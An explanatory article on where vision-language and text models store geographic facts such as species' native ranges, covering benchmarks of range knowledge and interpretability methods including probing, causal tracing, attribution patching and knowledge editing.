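# Where vision-language models store geographic facts, and how they use them to describe images

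## Vision-language models and the geographic facts they hold

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. When asked to describe a photograph of a tiger in the Berlin zoo, it may generate "a tiger, a large cat native to Asia." The photograph doesn't show where tigers are native, so that fact comes from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterward. Researchers call the information a model can produce this way its parametric knowledge.

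A description of the Berlin tiger can be right or wrong about the species, its native range (where the species occurs naturally) and the photo location (where the picture was taken). "A tiger in a forest in Thailand" gets the species right and places the animal within its native range, but the photo location is wrong because the picture was taken in Germany. "A tiger, a cat native to Germany" wrongly gives the correct photo location as the native range. If the model mistakes the tiger for a leopard, it may describe the leopard's range accurately, but the sentence will still be wrong about the animal in the picture.

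Naming the species is a source of error, at least in small models. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested four vision-language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, along with a specialist model, on 96 species. All of them did far better than chance, but accuracy was 9.6 to 26.6 percentage points lower on camera-trap images than on clean photographs. When the models could answer freely, 5.9 to 9.6% of the responses were well-formed names of species that do not exist and therefore have no geographic range.

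"Tiger" may also be too coarse an answer, as two photographs from the Berlin zoo show. One is of an Indochinese tiger, from a population that now survives only in Myanmar and Thailand. The other, from 1899, is of a Caspian tiger, from a population that lived between eastern Turkey and western China and died out in the 1970s. The species and photo location are the same, but the two populations' ranges do not overlap.

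### A range is an area

Researchers usually write a stored fact as a triplet. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting and editing such facts, gives the example (Rome, "is located in", Italy). One word completes this fact, so an experimenter can track that word's probability. "The tiger is native to" has several true completions, including Asia, India, Sumatra and the Russian Far East. Even Asia, the safest of these, includes large areas where no tiger has ever lived.

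In the International Union for Conservation of Nature's mapping standards for its Red List of threatened species (IUCN, 2021), a range polygon means that the species probably occurs only inside that boundary. The species does not necessarily live everywhere inside it, nor is it necessarily equally common throughout.

The boundary of a species' range is uncertain in time as well as in space. IUCN's *Definitions for Presence, Origin and Seasonal distribution codes* (2021) separhas areas where a species is extant, which normally requires records from the last 20 to 30 years, from areas where it is possibly extant, possibly extinct, extinct or of uncertain presence. A map of the tiger's range needs most of these codes. As of 2022, tigers occupied less than 7% of their historical distribution. Surveys recorded them in a national park in Laos in the 2010s, but more recent surveys have found none.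 Under these codes, the tiger is native to Turkey in origin but extinct there in presence, so anyone marking a model's answer to "Is the tiger native to Turkey?" has to decide whether the question is about origin or presence.

Occurrences outside the native range need separate treatment. IUCN has codes for introduced species, which people have moved beyond the historical range, and for vagrants, which turn up once or sporadically in places where they are not native. None of its origin codes fits a zoo animal. The TDWG's *Establishment Means Controlled Vocabulary List of Terms* (2026), a standard for biodiversity records, defines introduction as the establishment of a species by human agency outside its natural range. A tiger in an enclosure does not meet this definition because it has not become established. Under the same standard, what counts as native varies with "the local interpretation"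 of a natural range, so the reference answers one might use to check a model depend partly on convention.

This helps explain why most experiments on geographic facts use landmarks and countries. A landmark is in one city, which can be named in one word. But landmarks are poor tests of whether a model separates where a subject is from and where the photograph was taken, as in the zoo tiger example, because a photograph of the Eiffel Tower is normally taken in Paris. No known study follows a species' range from an image to a generated description. Landmark experiments therefore support only inferences about how models store ranges, and the two kinds of fact differ in ways that could make those inferences wrong.

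### From photograph to sentence

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that interpretability researchers often experiment on, has a simple version of each.

The vision encoder receives the photograph first. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses an encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions, at a resolution of 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts the image into square patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through layers that mix information between patches, so the vector for a patch of orange fur can come to carry information about the whole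 animal. The encoder has 24 of these layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

An adapter then converts the result into a form that the language model accepts. In the original LLaVA, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes it, the adapter was a single matrix multiplication,

$$H_v = W Z_v,$$

where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's output and $H_v$ holds vectors of the same length as those that the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the sizes for one version: 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in, and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out. These are the visual tokens. They share a format with words, but nothing obliges any one of them to correspond to a word such as "tiger".

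The model joins the visual tokens to the tokens of the user's question (words or pieces of words) and feeds the whole sequence to the backbone language model, the text model the system is built on. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the backbone has 32 layers. After each layer, every token position has a vector called a hidden state. Each layer adds its output to the previous hidden state, so information added at a position in an early layer can persist to the last. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

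Two kinds of component write to it. An attention head copies information from one token position to another: it might, for instance, carry something about the stripes from the visual tokens to the last word of the question. An MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Benz and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\, f(W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top} x),$$

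where $x$ is the residual stream vector at that position, the two $W$s are weight matrices and $f$ is a nonlinear function. Many researchers interpret this formula as a lookup. The columns of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ are keys, and when $x$ matches a key strongly, the MLP adds the corresponding column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, the value, to the stream. If tigers work like this, a hidden state that represents a tiger matches some key whose value makes "Asia" more likely. A rival interpretation treats the whole pattern $f(W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top} x)$ as one key, which would spread the fact across the matrix instead of confining it to a few columns.

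At the last position, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. In the formula for a language model that Vo gives, with the visual tokens $v$ added as a condition, the probability of a description is

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, v).$$

Once the model has written "tiger", that word is part of its input, and the backbone could in principle complete "native to" from the text alone. A question such as "Where is this animal native to?" doesn't name the animal, so the model has to identify it from the image. In both cases, the backbone is probably where the animal's range is stored, since it learned from large amounts of text before it was connected to an encoder. Training on images with captions may have added to what it stores, or changed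 it.

Other designs bring the image in elsewhere. In a cross-attention design, such as DeepMind's Flamingo of 2022, the visual tokens stay out of the word sequence, and extra attention layers inside the language model process them. Qwen3-VL, a more recent open model, keeps the adapter but adds a second route. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its adapter compresses each block of two by two visual features into one visual token, and DeepStack also injects features from several encoder layers into the language model. *Counting Circuits* (2026) places those injections in the first three layers of the backbone. Image information can therefore still reach the language model after an experimenter blanks out the visual tokens at the input. According to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026), the original DeepStack used the extra route for higher-resolution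 crops, while Qwen's version covers the same grid of patches as the main route.

Natively multimodal models process all kinds of input in one network from the start. Chameleon, for example, turns images into discrete tokens, much like words. Papers use different terms for these designs. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls LLaVA's design "late fusion" and counts Qwen3-VL as native. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) calls LLaVA's design "early fusion" because its image features join the text before the backbone's first layer. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), models without a separate vision encoder outperformed models with one at equal total size, but when the encoder's size was fixed, the gap narrowed significantly as the text model grew. The comparison did not cover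 where either kind of model stores facts.

A native model like Chameleon has no boundary between encoder and backbone at which to look for a stored fact. Such models have also been studied less. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) left out unified models that both understand and generate images, because they knew of no studies of how those models work internally. Some studies have appeared since, but An and colleagues still describe fusion through a vision encoder as the dominant approach to image comprehension, and most of the evidence on stored facts comes from models of that kind.

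### What "located" can mean

When researchers report that a model stores a fact in its middle layers, they may have any of three findings in mind.

A geographic fact may be readable from a model's hidden state. To test this, a researcher trains a linear probe, a simple model that predicts a property from hidden states, and checks its predictions on new examples. If the probe can recover "Asia" from the hidden state at the word "tiger", that state contains the information in an easily extracted form.

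A hidden state may be causally needed for the answer. To test this, the researcher replaces the hidden state at one position and layer, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether "Asia" has become less likely. Causal tracing is a related method that restores parts of a corrupted run to see which of them bring the right answer back. Strictly, it shows that a state is enough to restore the answer, not that the answer depends on it.

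Editing weights in a particular part of the model may also change the fact. For example, a researcher might alter one MLP so that the model places tigers in Africa. A good edit still works when someone rephrases the question, and it doesn't change where the model places other animals.

Probing and patching both work on hidden states, which exist only while the model processes an input. A stored fact must ultimately be in the weights, which persist between inputs, and editing is the only one of the three tests that changes them. The three tests often point to different layers.

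Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give the clearest demonstration that a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses the information. They trained a 12-layer vision model to count squares and rectangles. In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the patches containing objects with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those patches between images no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but swapping a single object's patch could change the answer from one to two. The later layers had probably stopped copying information out of the patches, so the count was still readable there but unused. The task was artificial and the model small, but if a probe reads "Asia" from a patch of tiger fur, the model may likewise not be using that information.

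The gap between readability and causal influence also appears in large models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B two kinds of text problem and looked for the direction in its hidden states that most affected its behaviour. At the layer where interventions worked best, that direction identified the kind of problem only 54% of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5%. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a text model's hidden states into separate features and switched groups of them off. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied links between a concept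 and its parent category and found that the size of the gap depended on the model. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both readability and causal influence, while in Qwen3 14B the links were often readable but had little influence.

Probes can still find information that a model uses. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) probed four vision-language models as they answered questions about diagrams, then replaced the hidden states where the probes were most accurate with an average over the dataset. All four models became less accurate on the colour and shape of nodes and the colour of edges, which suggests that they had been using the information the probes read about these simple visible attributes. A native range is not visible in an image, and whether models also use the information that probes can read about it is an open question.

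The layers where editing works match causal tracing results even less closely. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that the text model GPT-J completed correctly, then tried to overwrite each one at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised that only to 94.8%. Edits worked well at nearly every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had found little. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports similar findings from follow-up work on other models. The mismatch is not universal, however, since *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing across the layers of two text models of a newer type and found a correlation of 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other.

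A case from Benz and colleagues suggests that an edit can succeed in the wrong place. They edited the text model GPT2-XL to complete "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". Before the edit, the first trace of South Africa among the model's ten most likely next words appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. The edit apparently produced the desired answer without using the process that had produced the old one. Likewise, successfully editing a model to put tigers in Africa may not show much about how it previously arrived at Asia.

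Even a single method can give several locations for a single fact. When Benz and colleagues traced where GPT2-XL stores the Eiffel Tower's location, three wordings of the sentence pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20. The traces tended to fall in the same region of the model, and the researchers tried only a handful of facts and treat the result as a reason for further work. Traces for a tiger's range are unlikely to be more consistent, because the range has many correct answers at several scales, while the Eiffel Tower is in a single city.

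## How much models know about where species live

A researcher has to check that a model can state a species' range before looking for the part of the model that stores it. The cleanest check uses only text, so that a wrong answer can't come from misidentifying the animal in a photograph. Even then, the score depends heavily on the form of the question and on the map or record used to grade the answer.

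### One species, one place

The simplest question asks whether a species occurs at a given place. Elliott and Fortes (2024), in *Toward Reliable Biodiversity Information Extraction From Large Language Models*, put 23,334 of these to GPT-4, on the pattern "Does X naturally occur in Y? Yes or no." Just over half paired a plant or animal with a place where iDigBio, a database of biological collections, has a record of it. For the rest, the researchers shuffled the places among the species and threw out any pair that matched a record. They asked each question ten times and predicted that the species was present when

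$$a\,n_{\mathrm{yes}} + b\,n_{\mathrm{no}} \ge c,$$

where $n_{\mathrm{yes}}$ and $n_{\mathrm{no}}$ count the two answers. They fitted the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ to data, to correct for any habit GPT-4 had of favouring one word.

The system still predicted absence for 76% of the pairs. Those predictions were right only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for predictions of presence. These figures imply that the system was right about 62% of the time overall and missed nearly two-thirds of the recorded occurrences. A "no" from GPT-4 was therefore weak evidence that the species was absent, or even that GPT-4 had any information about it.

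Elliott and Fortes trained a second model to estimate how far to trust each prediction, based on factors such as how much the answer changed with the wording, how many records exist for the species, and how well GPT-4 could classify the species. Among the 30% of predictions with the highest estimates, accuracy rose to 88% for absence and 86% for presence.

Wording can also change what the question means. To test GPT-4's sensitivity to phrasing, the researchers used seven versions that they treated as equivalent, including "naturally occur in" and "Can one observe". These two amount to the same thing for a sugar maple in a forest, but not for the tiger in the Berlin zoo, which can be observed in Berlin but doesn't naturally occur there. A model that answers yes to one version and no to the other may therefore be consistent.

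The "no" questions are also weak because a missing collection record doesn't show that a species is absent, and a place drawn at random may be so far from the range that the question is easy. Expert range maps avoid the first problem by giving every location an answer. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Location Encoding Methods for Species Distribution Modelling* (2026), which tests specialised prediction methods, not chatbots, divides the globe into cells of about 253 square kilometres. It counts a species as present in a cell if the cell's centre lies inside the IUCN map, and as absent otherwise. Some of those presences will be wrong, since IUCN polygons can include unoccupied areas. The study also kept only species for which 90% of the sightings on iNaturalist, a platform for nature observations, fell inside the map. Maps and sightings probably agree less well for the species it left out.

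*SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for predicting distributions, builds its reference ranges for plants from whole regions and drops records that botanists have flagged as introduced, extinct or doubtful. The result is closer to a native range than a collection of sightings is, but it loses detail within each region. Finer records are not always available. According to *OCELOT* (2026), the biodiversity database GBIF deliberately blurs the locations of sensitive species because precise ones could help poachers.

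The best-known test of language models against range data comes from *Large language models possess some ecological knowledge, but how much?* (Dorm, Millard and colleagues, 2025). They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o whether species were present at particular places and compared the answers with expert data. Their published code has two versions of the task, one that gives coordinates and one that gives a country, with reference data from IUCN. The models were around 20 percentage points more accurate than naive baselines, a clear sign that they store information about ranges, although both models are now old. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tests how a model ranks species for a place by asking which of 20 species someone is most likely to observe at given coordinates.

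### From points to a map

Elliott and Fortes mapped the ranges of four species, including the sugar maple and the nine-banded armadillo, by asking GPT-4 yes/no questions about whether each species was present in each of the 3,109 counties and county-equivalents of the contiguous United States. With ten answers per county, each wording of the question required 31,090 answers per species. The maps generally showed the species wherever iDigBio had records, and the predictions were least certain near the edges of the range. The maps mainly left out outlying records, such as those of sugar maples in the southeast. Those records may be misidentifications or planted trees, so the map could be more accurate than the data there. The researchers had to compare the maps with the records by eye because they had no reliable data on where the four species were absent.

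Dorm and colleagues scored their range maps with F1, which combines two proportions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the mapped area that belongs to the true range, and recall, $R$, is the share of the true range that the map covers. A map that coloured all of Asia for the tiger would have high recall and very low precision. The two models did much worse at mapping ranges than at judging presence. Dorm and colleagues write that the models "reach only a third of the mean F1 score", which could mean an F1 of about 0.33 or a third of what some comparison achieved. The gap between the tasks makes sense, because knowing the right continent is often enough to answer a question about a single point, while drawing a good map also requires knowing the range's boundary.

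An informal experiment with many language models used the same point-by-point method to test a simpler fact, whether each location on a grid of latitudes and longitudes was land or water. A model with 500 million parameters answered "land" everywhere. A larger one from the same family, with 7 billion, produced smooth blobs roughly where the continents are, and some of the biggest models produced recognisable coastlines. The smoothness suggests that the smaller models hold a rough layout of the Earth, because a list of memorised places would more likely have produced specks of land around cities. A version of one model given extra training on code produced a visibly worse map than the original, so a poor map doesn't prove that the model never learned the geography.

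Using coordinates in questions about species can make it hard to tell whether a model knows where a species lives. If a model denies that tigers live at a particular latitude and longitude in western Thailand, it may not know the tiger's range, or it may know the range but fail to connect the coordinates with Thailand. A person who could sketch Southeast Asia from memory might also fail this question. Asking the model which country the point is in, or repeating the tiger question with the place's name, would help distinguish the two explanations.

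Asking a model for a whole distribution map also tests whether it can make one, so a failed map doesn't by itself show whether the model lacked knowledge of the distribution or only the ability to draw it. Peregrym, Kozak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing ChatGPT for taxonomic and floristic studies*, tried ChatGPT on botanical tasks across several continents. They mostly failed to get working distribution maps or runnable code from it, and they found errors in how it interpreted distribution data.

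### Lists of countries

A list of countries is easier to collect and requires the model to produce the places itself, but it is coarse. Russia belongs on the tiger's list, so a model that placed tigers across all of Siberia would get the same score as one that placed them only in the Russian Far East.

Uryu (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information*, ran the largest test of this kind, on 21,955 species that IUCN had assessed in 2022 and 2023. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, all without web search. For the distribution task, each model received a species name and had to pick the countries where it lives from a standard list of 195. The five models averaged 45.6%, and GPT-4.1 scored highest at 53.4%. They averaged 94.9% on taxonomy and 27.2% on conservation status, such as "endangered" or "least concern".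 A model that always named the most common conservation category would have scored 32.2%.

Uryu interprets the contrast as a gap between retrieving knowledge and reasoning about it. The question formats explain at least part of the contrast. The taxonomy task was multiple choice, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 91.8% when the wrong options were close relatives of the right one. The distribution task required a complete list, often with several entries. A model that knew a frog's range about as well as its taxonomy could still pick the right family from a few options but leave out two of the frog's five countries.

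The 45.6% is also hard to interpret. Uryu describes it as partial credit for "per-country set overlap" but gives no formula, and the standard measures of overlap in the same paper are far lower. Mean precision was 23.4%, mean recall was 20.5%, and the Jaccard index, which is the number of countries on both lists divided by the number on either, was 20.4%. An average F1 over the same answers couldn't be higher than about 22%, the midpoint of precision and recall, so the 45.6% must come from a more generous scoring rule.

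Those lower figures are also questionable, because Uryu's summary gives 20.4% as the rate of exact matches, where the model named every correct country and no others. An exact match scores 100% on precision, recall and Jaccard, so these answers alone would account for nearly all of the three averages, and partly right lists would have contributed almost nothing. Either one of the numbers is mislabeled or the measures failed to credit partly right lists. Uryu's statement that 77% of the countries named were wrong relies on the same precision figure, so it is doubtful too. The study is safer to use for comparing groups of species, since they were all scored the same way.

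### Uneven coverage

The models averaged 53.5% on distribution for vertebrates but only 16.7% for fungi. Their taxonomy scores were much closer, at 95.6% and 87.5%, so a model that can place a fungus in its family may still be unable to identify where it grows. Uryu attributes the difference to the scarcity of text about fungi, which is plausible, though the sample included only 224 fungi.

The models scored 59.2% on amphibians and 51% on mammals, although it would be surprising if they knew more about amphibians. Uryu suggests that many amphibians have small, well-defined ranges that are easier to learn. Small ranges also make the test easier, because a frog confined to one mountain has only one country on its list, and a model can get full marks by naming the country without knowing which mountain.

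How well known a species is probably also matters within groups, but the best current evidence is about names and classification. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Long-Tail Plant Taxonomic Knowledge with PTTB-600* (2026) tested 31 models or settings in May 2026 with questions written in Chinese. The six best answered 97 to 99% of ordinary specialist questions correctly, but only 63 to 90% of those about rare plant names and fine distinctions. None of the rare-plant questions were multiple choice, so the two sets differ in more than rarity. Still, a model that can't name a genus is unlikely to answer questions about its range correctly.

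Nobody seems to have broken down range accuracy by continent for current models. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists, provides indirect evidence. Models of every family and size did worst on material about Africa and Asia and best on the Americas and Europe. The questions cover general facts, and 78% of them come from North American content. But a species' range is often a list of countries, and the same imbalance in training text could affect answers about ranges. If so, models would be least accurate about ranges in some of the regions with the most species.

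A model may answer even when it has no stored fact to draw on. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented microbe names and explicitly allowed them to reply that a name was unknown. The share of invented names treated as real ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The test did not cover geographic ranges, but invented names would be a useful control in tests that do. A model that gives an invented moth a European range is using something other than a stored fact about that moth, perhaps the sound of its name or the fact that many moths in its training text were European.

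### Newer and smaller models

Models from 2026 get almost all easier questions right. In *BAGEL*, Shen, Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini write four-option questions from Wikipedia articles about animals, then asked other models those questions without showing them the articles. The questions include 281 about geographic distribution.

| Model | Distribution questions answered correctly |
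|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both did better on distribution than on any of the other seven topics drawn from Wikipedia, which included diet, behaviour and taxonomy. This doesn't show that they could draw the ranges, since at least one question can be answered from the animal's name: it asks where the Andean flamingo is native to, and the correct option is the Andes. The questions also leave out animals whose Wikipedia articles are missing or very short, which are the ones a model is least likely to have read about. The models had probably seen the articles in training, but this matters less here than in most benchmarks because researchers hope to locate what a model retains from such text. No one appears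 to have repeated the 2025 tests of country lists or range maps on models of this generation, so it is unknown how much their finer knowledge has improved.

Experiments on a model's internals often use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the middle of the table matters more for them. Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know a fact, Mistral 7B's score of 78.6% implies that it knows about 71% of the answers, and Qwen3 8B's 82.6% implies about 77%. The true shares are probably lower, because a model can often rule out an implausible option without knowing the answer.

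Such models therefore contain some information about the ranges of most well-documented animals, at the level of a continent or region, but for many animals they contain none that an experiment could detect. Anyone running an experiment on ranges would need to keep only the facts that the model already gets right, as Hase and colleagues did, before interpreting a failure to find a fact in the model. Preferably, the model should get each fact right when asked in several wordings and without answer options.

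## Finding where a text model keeps a geographic fact

Once a model reliably gets a fact right, a researcher can look for the parts that produce the answer. The methods come from experiments on text models, mostly using facts about landmarks, people, companies and countries. No known study has used them to trace a species' range, so the claims below about tigers and apes are inferences.

### Three runs of one sentence

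In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing for facts, using Seattle's Space Needle as their example. The experimenter runs the model three times on the incomplete sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of".

In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally while the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name before the first layer. The noise hides which landmark the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely. The restored run starts with the same noise, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one token position and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

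The indirect effect of that hidden state is the difference it makes to the right answer:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.55 in the restored run. The indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. The noise lowered the probability by 0.75, so restoring a single hidden state recovered two-thirds of the loss. Repeating the restored run for every position and layer gives a map of how much each state affects the prediction.

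Real effects are smaller on average. Across 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Benz and colleagues identified nearby layers in their traces of the Eiffel Tower in the same model. The last token makes sense as the location because each token in these models can only use information from itself and earlier tokens, so "Needle" is the first place where the whole name is available. States in the final layers at the end of the sentence also had large effects, but the model produces its answer from those states, so they would matter wherever the fact was stored.

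Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the last token of the name, the MLPs had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored a hidden state while freezing the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, which suggests that they had mattered because later MLPs used them. Freezing attention instead did not cause this loss. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and conjectured that any of those layers could hold any given fact.

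Because noise is an imprecise way to corrupt a sentence, many experimenters now use a second sentence that differs in one detail, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of", and copy hidden states between the two runs. They can then directly measure how strongly the model favours "Seattle" over "Rome" using logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) favour the difference between the two logits because probability exaggerates changes near a threshold. If "Seattle" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, a component that raises the logit difference from −4 to −2 adds about 0.10 to the probability of "Seattle", while one that raises it from −2 to 0 adds about 0.38. Measured by probability, the second component would look almost four times as important, although both contributed equally to the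 logit difference.

### A faster estimate

Patching needs a separate run for every state it tests. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a way to estimate all those effects together. The experimenter performs one clean run and one corrupted run, then calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each activation (any value the model computes along the way) on a score $M$, such as the logit difference. For an activation $a$, the estimated effect of restoring it is

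$$\hat{\Delta} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a},$$

where the gradient comes from the corrupted run. If an activation is a single number that equals 3 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and its gradient is 0.2, restoring it should raise the score by about 0.4. The gradient costs about as much as two ordinary runs, so the whole procedure costs about as much as four, a 30,000-fold saving.

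The saving grows with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Prompts with images are also long because they include visual tokens.

The formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the corrupted value to the clean one. Nanda found this a decent approximation for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one attention head, but a bad one for a whole residual stream. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the formula can miss an important component. An attention head may give almost all its weight to one token, so that a tiny change does nothing while a full replacement would redirect it. Or a component may raise the score directly and lower it through later layers, so a small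 error in either estimate can make the total look close to zero.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. To a second approximation, the true effect is

$$\Delta \approx \hat{\Delta} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two activations and $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes. Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a warning score. When it is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and even the sign may be wrong. Calculating the extra term in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. A correction based only on the patched neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving the estimate alone.

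The shortcut's accuracy varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and real effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation and were about twice as large as the real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots, and in one of them the correlation was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those models were following instructions, not recalling facts, but the result is a reason to check the shortcut on each new model. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to rank components, then actually patching the top ones. This catches components that only looked important but misses important ones that the estimate ranked low.

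### From the name to the answer

Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer, but not the route the information takes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied the route by blocking attention between chosen positions and watching the answer's probability fall. They used about 1,200 correctly completed facts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Their account has three steps:

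1. Early MLPs enrich the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name with many things associated with the subject.
2. Information about the relation, such as "is in the city of", moves to the final position.
3. Attention heads in later layers copy the matching attribute from the subject to the final position.

The evidence for the order of the last two steps comes from the layers where blocking had the largest effect. Cutting the final position off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the rest of the sentence lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers.

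To see what enrichment adds, Geva and colleagues converted the hidden state at the end of each name into a ranking of words. Close to half of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An enriched state therefore holds loose associations along with facts. The state at "tiger" might well make both "India" and "Africa" more likely, since articles about big cats mention both, and the later steps would have to pick out the right one.

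This account places less of the fact in the middle MLPs than Meng and colleagues' account did. Geva and colleagues found that an attention head extracted the attribute in about 70% of cases, and that these heads often encoded links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Some of what a model stores about a place may therefore be in the attention heads, which were thought only to carry it.

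### Single neurons and many small contributions

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts at a much finer scale, in individual MLP neurons. Each neuron is one entry of the key-matching step. They studied BERT, an older 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They scored each neuron by raising its value gradually from zero to normal and adding up the gradient along the way, then kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact.

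One of the facts tested is that Kuwait is in Asia. The four neurons chosen for this fact, in layers 6 to 10, responded strongly to "Kuwait is a country in Western Asia" and hardly at all to a web page about the Asia Society's content on Kuwait. This suggests that they respond to the relation between "Kuwait" and "Asia" as well as to the words themselves. Across all facts, setting the chosen neurons' activations to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling the activations raised it by 31%.

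The study found an average of 4.13 such neurons per fact, but this doesn't measure how many neurons store a fact, because the researchers adjusted their threshold until the average fell between two and five. Without the chosen neurons, 71% of the probability remained, so much of what supports each answer must lie elsewhere.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar and found it just as easy to localise. One BERT neuron responded to both "this" and "that", and another to both "these" and "those". They also tested the editing method that Meng and colleagues had built on their traces. If an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", but it often didn't. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLPs store patterns of word use and that calling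 these patterns knowledge is "at best, an oversimplification". These failures may be better evidence about editing than about storage, since a model could store a fact separately in each direction. For species' ranges, "The tiger is native to" and "Wild cats native to India include" would then draw on different weights.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, explain why no single component seems to hold the whole answer. Working mainly with Pythia-2.8b, they measured how much each component at the final position raised the score of each possible answer to prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and raised the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads read from "country" and raised the scores of many countries, whatever the subject was. A third group did both, and MLPs also raised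 many countries. The model answered "Italy" because all of these sources raised its score.

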